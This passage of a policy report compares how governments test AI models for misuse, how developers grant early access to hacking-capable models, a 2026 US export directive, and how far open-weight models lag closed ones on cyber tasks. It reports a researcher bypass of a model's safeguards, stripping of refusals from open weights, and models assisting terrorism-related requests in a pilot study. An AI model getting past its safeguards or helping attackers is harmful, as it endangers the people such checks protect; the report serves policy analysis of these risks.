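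| Who tests | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | The developer or a hired assessor, with official review |
| What is disclosed | A report to the AI Office | Nothing the public must see | A public plan and risk summary | An assessment for the authorities |
| What happens on failure | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible recall | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Refused registration, correction orders or suspension |

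The US order and the Chinese rules barely overlap. A model could pass every Chinese content test and be very good at hacking hospital computer systems. A model that the NSA judges harmless could still fail the Chinese tests because it answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

### One model in three markets

Suppose a Canadian developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to sell access to it in the EU, the United States and China. (The leading American developers don't offer their models in China.) The developer wants to write one test report for all three.

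Much of the report could be the same for all three governments. Each needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. Tests of whether the model refuses to help a terrorist build a bomb would be relevant in both Brussels and Beijing, though the Chinese authorities would want the questions in Chinese. The results could differ between languages, since agents in the Network's joint exercise behaved less safely in some than in others. Records of how the developer detects and closes abusive accounts would be useful everywhere.

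The hacking results would transfer less well. If the model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, the developer could report this to the AI Office and explain which risk tier the model had reached. But the developer couldn't tell from that result whether US rules covered the model, because the NSA's threshold might correspond to three successes in ten or to nine, or its benchmark might measure something else. The developer would have to ask the NSA, and if the NSA said the model was covered, the AI Office couldn't tell whether the NSA's threshold was higher or lower than its own tiers.

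Foreign institutes can't match a threshold without knowing what it is. Even if UK AISI built a harder test than the NSA's, it couldn't show that the two were equivalent. The US government could share the benchmark with close allies that have people cleared to read it, but that would exclude most of the Network. It could also run its own test on models that foreign institutes have tested and publish only whether each one was covered. After a few dozen models, outsiders could estimate the threshold, which may be what the NSA wants to prevent.

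The developer would send the biology results to the EU's AI Office. They would serve no purpose under the US executive order, although CAISI might use them. In China, the developer would need a separate set of results on political content, which the EU and the United States would ignore.

The developer might also have to repeat at least some of its tests. If the NSA's findings led it to retrain the model in February, its January results would be for an older version, and it would need new ones before sending its report to Brussels in time for the April release. A common format wouldn't remove this extra work, but it would make clear which results were out of date.

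### Tools for fitting regimes together

International standards give companies in different countries a common procedure. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by ISO and another global standards body, the International Electrotechnical Commission. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct mistakes. Experts from China and the United States belong to the committee that wrote it. Auditors can certify a company against the standard, but the certificate covers the organisation rather than its models. A company could hold one and sell a model that helps criminals, provided that it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures.

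A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and has worked on others with Singapore and Japan. A company that has documented its risk assessment for one framework can see where the same document fits in the other. This saves paperwork, and governments can create crosswalks without changing any law. But a crosswalk doesn't oblige a regulator to accept the document, and two requirements in the same row may differ in strictness.

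Mutual recognition does create such an obligation. Each side usually keeps its own rules but accepts tests by the other side's laboratories. Under an agreement that the EU and the United States signed in 1998, an American laboratory can certify that a radio meets European rules. The agreement covered six areas, and progress in some was very slow. The two sides fully recognised each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines only in 2019, after officials from each side had assessed how the other's inspectors worked.

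Countries have hardly begun to recognise each other's requirements on AI misuse. In January 2024 the EU and the United States committed to work towards recognising each other's cybersecurity requirements for connected consumer products, such as baby monitors. This could spare manufacturers a second round of testing, but those requirements cover whether a product resists attack, not whether an AI model helps an attacker. Britain and Canada's promise to work on compatible standards is more relevant to AI misuse, but it also commits them only to work towards a goal.

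One government can also recognise another's rules without a treaty. California's law lets the state designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Developers that follow the federal rule then meet the state's incident-reporting duty. The EU could in principle recognise an American test report too, but it would first need to read the test method, so the executive order's classified benchmark could not qualify.

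### How much alignment is worth having

Separate regimes waste scarce expertise. Few people can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would help someone make a pathogen. If five governments each demand a separate study, those people will repeat one another's work. Large developers can afford the duplicate studies more easily than small developers can. Differences between regimes also allow regulatory arbitrage.

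But a single test can consistently miss some dangerous models. If two governments use the same test and it catches 70% of dangerous models, together they still miss 30%. They would miss only 9% if one of them used a different test that was equally good and made unrelated mistakes. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the gain would be smaller, and it would disappear if the governments didn't tell each other what they had found. Developers also learn to do well on tests they expect, which is easier when there is only one.

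Governments also disagree about what counts as misuse. A single standard on political speech for the EU and China would either make European chatbots refuse legitimate criticism or require China to give up a main purpose of its rules. Differences in penalties matter less. Japan relies on advice and the EU on fines, but both can use the same evidence about a model, and a few years of experience may show which approach works better.

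The case for common standards is therefore strongest for how testers describe their work: the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the uncertainty in the result. Governments could agree on these without changing their thresholds or revealing secret tasks. Agreeing on common thresholds is riskier while nobody knows where they should be, because the number that many governments would most easily accept is likely to be one that few models exceed.

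## Who gets early access to models that can find software flaws

A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital's staff repair them or help a thief break in. Some developers therefore give such a model to vetted defenders before general release, or instead of it. This arrangement, known as structured access, helps only if defenders repair many of the flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have such a model within 6 to 12 months. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that the agency, ENISA, warned in November that AI is also shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

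### From choosing partners to repairing software

The developer first chooses who gets access. For Project Glasswing, its structured-access programme, Anthropic looks for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of those it added in June, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these organisations maintain software that others rely on.

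Each organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, because anyone who took over its account could use the model too.

Partners then run the model on their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. One was wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The model built an attack on it that would have let a criminal pass off a fake bank website as the real one.

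Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's software normally reports it privately to the people who maintain the code. By custom, the finder publishes the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainers, and the delay gives users time to install the fix. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them.

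The maintainers then write and release a repair, or patch, and every user has to install it.

### Why repair takes longest

On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
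| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

People do the slow steps after a flaw is found. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to change the code without breaking the programs that depend on it. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies fixing their own code were much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Claude model.

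The backlog is growing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches in early September. Over the next two months, Claude models found 11,813 more candidates and maintainers released 208 more patches, or one for every 57 new candidates. Some patches were probably still on the way, since by Garrity's count roughly half of the reports in the November total went out after early September. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

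The European Commission considers installing patches even harder than releasing them, and it expects delays to worsen as AI finds more flaws.

Outsiders have questioned how serious the flaws are. Garrity found that, among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, but only one was a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that the company was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. The dashboard now gives more details, including over 100 public records of individual flaws. If the maintainers' ratings are typical, there are far fewer emergencies than Anthropic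 first suggested, but still thousands of serious flaws to repair.

### From April to June 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview to test their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). There were 12 named partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed ones, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). UK AISI also had access and published an evaluation that month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that British banks were due to get access next.

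No EU agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* reports that banks, regulators and governments outside the United States lobbied for access or at least a briefing. On 11 May, OpenAI said it planned to offer the European AI Office GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the European companies that already had GPT-5.5, according to the British business magazine Raconteur.

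Three weeks later Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). OpenAI's offer may have helped, though nobody has shown that it did. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. It didn't name them, but Information Age magazine reported that Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and Australian companies.

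### The export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It made Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, available to the public, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

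Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept little from attackers that they could not get from other models.

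Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government published neither its order nor its evidence. But a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis. The department regularly uses that law to send companies private letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but it had never issued such an order against all foreigners. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect the government was singling the company out.

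A short pause can be reasonable when officials don't yet know how much a bypass lets people do. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. The stronger objection is that the order excluded people by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. It barred a nurse from Manila working in Chicago but not an American thief. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards to get around.

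On 26 June the government let a small group of US defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the aim was to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced the return, it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

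To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the US government, but no other government, earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had called for an end to the restrictions in an open letter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Leading critics said the order weakened the allies' common defence. The order also strengthened the case in Brussels for European models. The European Commission's July plan warned of depending on AI "made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off".

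### OpenAI's programme and the EU's blueprint

OpenAI grants access in steps. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get a version that refuses fewer security requests, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works.
- A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as authorised penetration tests, with stronger identity checks and monitoring.

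Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a published flaw affects it. The standard model will help the hospital check its software version but won't write an attack. At the second level of access, the model will build a demonstration of the attack on a test machine. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the attack on a live system.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled, so vetted users get roughly the same ability with fewer restrictions. Verified users must protect their accounts against phishing, and at the second level of access the model still refuses to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. Defenders apply to join OpenAI's program, whereas Anthropic mostly picked its partners. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's group was larger.

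The EU wants common rules for such programmes. The European Commission and ENISA are to publish a blueprint for structured access in the last quarter of 2026. In it, they will propose criteria for different kinds of users, such as national authorities, power companies and researchers, and explain how to identify these users. They will also set security conditions, ask developers for early notice of new programmes, and help organisations with access share what they learn.

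The blueprint should also include a plan for what the EU does if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. Separately, the Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states. But the blueprint is guidance and creates no new duties for developers. It can make it easier for Anthropic to give a Portuguese power company access, but it can't require Anthropic to do so or stop the US government from blocking it.

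### How wide the circle should be

The case for limiting early access to a small group is that each extra user adds an account that could be stolen or misused. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing control of its access. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 18%. With 10,000, about ten losses a year are likely. The developer can close a stolen account, but an attacker may already have used it to find a useful flaw.

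The case for giving many organisations early access is that attackers also target those a developer leaves out. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

Wider access would help more with locally built software than with shared open-source code. For shared code, a few finders already produce more reports than maintainers can handle, so another hundred would mostly lengthen the queue. Repairs to shared code also help countries that have no access to the models. Anthropic's list of flaws, for example, includes a serious one in DHIS2, a free system that many lower-income countries use to manage health data. But nobody in California will scan the billing system that a local company built for a hospital in Nairobi, so the hospital or the company has to do it, and needs a capable model to do it well.

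Private control puts everyone outside the company at a disadvantage, since Anthropic can choose its partners without naming them or publishing all its criteria. Under Executive Order 14409, developers taking part in the US review choose trusted partners together with the US government, which has its own reasons to put American organisations first. The June order and the September delay in Britain's testing of Mythos 5.1 affected close US allies, so being an ally doesn't guarantee access.

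### Aligning with a superpower or coordinating

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that middle powers can respond in two ways. A country can align with the United States or China, offering a leading AI company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Or it can coordinate with others in the same position.

Aligning with one of those two countries helps because the next big advance in hacking ability will probably come from one of them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got nationwide access to a chatbot through an OpenAI programme. But Chatham House warned on 3 June that alignment wouldn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later the US order cut off both allies and rivals.

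Coordination would build on the Network of national AI institutes, which shares methods but isn't set up for political action. Chatham House wants the network's members to share threat information and support rapid response teams that can work across borders. Countries would also form information-sharing groups with companies and negotiate with AI developers as a bloc. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host confidential talks in an emergency.

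None of this would have restored access to Mythos 5 in June. Coordination can help a country cope with an attack, but it brings access only if the group has something that the company or government controlling the model wants. Large customers have some influence over a company. Allied governments may have more influence over Washington, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in making advanced chips, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI to settle disputes over export controls. Kenya belongs to the Network but makes no chipmaking machines, so it would depend on other members to bargain for it.

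### What an access standard would have to settle

An agreed standard would first have to define who qualifies for early access. Few organisations in a country of five million could meet a test based on harm to 100 million people, unless they supply software abroad. If the test were instead the share of a country's people who depend on a service, a small country's only power grid operator would qualify. A neutral rule would also judge users by their work and security instead of their nationality.

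Someone must check applicants, and developers can't easily investigate organisations such as water companies in every country. National cyber agencies could vouch for organisations in their own countries if other governments and developers accepted their checks. That would require common rules on account security, logging and permission to test a system. A government that attacks foreign networks might also vouch for its own hackers, so developers would need the right to refuse applicants.

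The parties to the standard would have to agree on who may see the list of unrepaired flaws, how quickly finders must report them and who pays for repairs. Without these rules, a government could use early access to collect flaws for its spies. The custom of giving maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly may also need revising, since attackers are getting faster and maintainers already can't keep up.

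Withdrawing access is the hardest part. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score low on the first measure. With a shared scale, governments could agree in advance what score justifies a suspension, how long it may last and who can appeal. They could also agree to let vetted defenders keep access while a developer repairs the public version, so that a hospital in the middle of fixing its software doesn't lose the model.

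## How open-weight releases limit what a coalition can do

A coalition can agree on filters, account checks and rules for suspending access, but these only work on closed models, and the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its patients' data in the building, and no developer can change or retire the model. The hospital can't lose access overnight, the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June. A criminal who downloads the same model gets the same privacy and uninterrupted access.

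### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers can filter requests, monitor use, ban accounts and apply later fixes only when requests pass through their own servers, so these measures don't affect copies of published weights running elsewhere.

Trained refusals remain in a model's published weights, but people who have the weights can remove them, often cheaply. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should include refusals anyway, since people can sometimes strip safety features from closed models too. Refusals also stop users who don't try to get around them.

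Skills that a model never learned are harder to restore. Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company had not intended to teach the model hacking, but found that it was learning it from security material in its general training data and from security tasks later in training. Moonshot removed both from training before the open release. It then tested whether the model could take control of software such as the Linux kernel through a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained on all the data succeeded in 90.5% of tasks within three attempts. The released version failed twice as often but still succeeded in 81.0%. Moonshot ran the test itself, and outsiders can't check the figures.

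Other methods are still experimental. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe attempts to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model or to make it resist tampering. Critics object that these methods damage useful abilities or that people can get around them. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on the methods.

A model's size also offers some protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want to use it must rent computers or go through a hosting company. The host can check its customers and filter their requests. But this protection fails once a single host offers the model to anyone who pays.

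### How far behind open models are

The preparation window is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in models without effective safeguards. During it, defenders can fix vulnerabilities that attackers will soon be able to find. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public measurement of this window for hacking. It compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

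UK AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in web applications or breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from 18 that need only a general technical background to eight that would normally take someone with at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

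The gap between open and closed models was wider on simulated company networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. On the 32-step network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was released. UK AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model better than the second best. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

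The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if some of those runs make progress. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' list prices, and the real costs may differ because UK AISI ran the open models on other companies' computers.

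AISI lists several limitations of its study. It didn't tune its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested them on only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders. The results cover only hacking and can't be extended to biology. AISI also couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

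Later tests suggest that they have. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding from September that GLM-5.3, the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, built complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for the same model, based on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from hacking tests.

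On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provided a newer comparison between open-weight and closed models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, about five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, much as UK AISI and CAISI had found with Kimi K3 in July. Removing the security data had evidently not kept its hacking skills far below those of the best closed models in June.

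UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models "has broadly held", because closed models have improved as well. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open models will reach the level of today's best closed ones.

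The lag may be shorter on general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days. But developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests. Clark suspected this of Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

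The chairmen of two US House committees concluded in November that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in hacking. Measured lags for recent open models range from about four to seven months, so the six-month figure is roughly right, but whether that lag is safe depends on how much time defenders need.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a closed model that can find a new class of software flaw appears on 1 January. Defenders get access the same day and need nine months to find the flaws, write repairs and install them everywhere, so they finish on 1 October. If open models are seven months behind, attackers have the same ability from 1 August, and defenders are exposed for two months. If the lag is four months, attackers have it from 1 May, and defenders are exposed for five months.

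The nine-month figure is an assumption. In practice there is no clear end date, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws was still growing in November.

In general, the exposure is the repair time, plus any delay before defenders get the closed model, minus the lag. If the result is negative, defenders finish in time.

| Case | Repair time | Delay in access | Lag | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
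| Starting case | 9 months | none | 4–7 months | 2–5 |
| The lag shrinks by two months | 9 months | none | 2–5 months | 4–7 |
| Repair takes three months less | 6 months | none | 4–7 months | 0–2 |
| Developers publish weights three months later | 9 months | none | 7–10 months | 0–2 |
| Defenders get the closed model two months late | 9 months | 2 months | 4–7 months | 4–7 |

The last case resembles that of the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic invited to use Mythos about eight weeks after the first partners. Defenders who never get a closed model, such as a small hospital in Nairobi, can begin only when the open model comes out, at the same time as the attackers, and are exposed for the full nine months.

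Counting months understates the value of extra time. Suppose there are 900 flaws and defenders repair 100 a month. If attackers get the model after four months, 500 flaws remain, and if they get it after seven, 200 remain. Adding up the months each remaining flaw stays open from then on gives a total exposure of 1,250 flaw-months in the first case and 200 in the second. The three extra months therefore reduce exposure to less than a sixth.

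Repairing faster and publishing later have the same effect in the table, but a foreign developer can undo only the delay in publishing. The example is simpler than reality, because attackers may steal a closed model or get past its safeguards before any open model catches up. The windows can also overlap. Mythos 5 arrived two months after Mythos Preview, so defenders had new flaws to repair long before they had finished repairing the old ones.

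### Whether models agree to help terrorists

A model can be capable of helping an attacker and still refuse. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorists' use of technology, examined this in a July 2026 pilot study. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). Each prompt asked for help with a terrorist activity, and the person asking either declared a wish to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

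About a third of the responses gave more help than an ordinary web search would. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harm and 42% when it was research. Part of that increase may be desirable, since real researchers ask such questions, but the models had no way to check who was asking. In 15% of responses, a model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or having an AI agent plan operations.

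Whether a model was open or closed did not explain how it behaved. The two safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. Two other open models in the pilot, whose refusals other people had already removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3's result applies only to the version its developer published.

The pilot's testers sent each prompt once, without following up or trying to get around a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have got more help. They covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse they had listed, and tested only four closed models, too few for a firm comparison with open ones. If the two stripped models received as many prompts as the others, they alone could account for up to seven percentage points of the third. Tech Against Terrorism, which campaigns for more testing of this kind, paid for the study and graded the answers.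 The results are a good reason to repeat the study independently and on a larger scale, but a weak basis for ranking developers.

### The argument between Amodei and the open-model companies

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data.

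The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still consider prohibition the wrong response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that many more people can find a model's weaknesses if they can examine it. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. The US order that shut down two Anthropic models in June is a good example of the danger of such dependence.

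They also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a government can correct a mistake afterwards, but it is riskier with open-weight models, because nobody can take them back after release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open models. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones wouldn't stop criminals. He instead proposes keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping companies from copying American models on an industrial scale by training on the models' answers, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

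Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If a vaccine took two years and open models were four to seven months behind, people would be exposed for 17 to 20 months. No developer is likely to delay a release for that long, so the case for withholding weights altogether is stronger for biology than for hacking. But nobody has shown that open models lag by the same amount in biology as in hacking.

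Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. But their disagreement is largely about facts, and evidence on hacking is starting to appear.

In the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in April. At the time of that argument, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. Within weeks came "Black October", when many serious flaws were disclosed in widely used software such as GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, whose newsletter signed the July letter, largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and many disclosures probably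 come from defenders doing their job. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, though Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

Open models have contributed to serious crime. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker might have succeeded with another tool.

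### What governments could require

Testing before release has the broadest support. Clark describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, for a US standards body that would examine models for up to 30 days before release. The review would be voluntary at first and later required by law. MacCarthy wants to require both open and closed models to pass a safety review before entering the US market. MacCarthy attributes the reported exclusion of open models from the current US review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies.

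Testers of an open model need to know what it can do after someone removes its refusals. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to remove the refusals themselves, test the model, and publish the results. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing its open model gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, it postponed the release, trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable tests.

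When each model is compared with existing ones, every release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model is only 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Moonshot's approach has the same problem. The company justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing out that it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but closed models keep improving. Özcan and colleagues instead propose agreed tiers of capability, with stricter conditions at each higher tier and some weights available only to verified users.

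Another option is staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. Moonshot already does this, but it planned a gap of only eleven days for both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A national institute could run a quick test in that time, but most repairs would take far longer.

MacCarthy would also place duties on the companies that store and run models. If a model failed its tests, US law could require Hugging Face to remove it and Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop running it. Some people would still get copies, as they do with other illegal material, but ordinary users would find it harder. Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting companies to check customers who run models that don't refuse harmful requests. These duties would work best for very large models, which few criminals can run on their own machines.

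In their November report, the two House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They fear a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to replace. Such a ban could protect a government office from a model with hidden faults, but an attacker abroad can ignore it. The chairmen also want to build up American open models, and a bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) has the same aim, but American weights would be just as impossible to recall as Chinese ones.

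Others would add no special limits on open models. The July signatories come closest to this position, although they support testing and protections against proven harms. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, has also championed open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that by September the US government had considered and rejected a ban.

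### If one capable country declines

Anyone can download weights from anywhere, so most of these measures depend on the least cautious country whose developers can build a dangerous model.

| Measure | If every capable country takes part | If one declines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Governments can stop or delay dangerous weights | Attackers download that country's untested model |
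| Staged release | Defenders gain the full delay | Defenders gain time only until that country's developers publish |
| Duties on hosts and repositories | Criminals struggle to find or rent a model without safeguards | They use hosts in that country, though some people give up |
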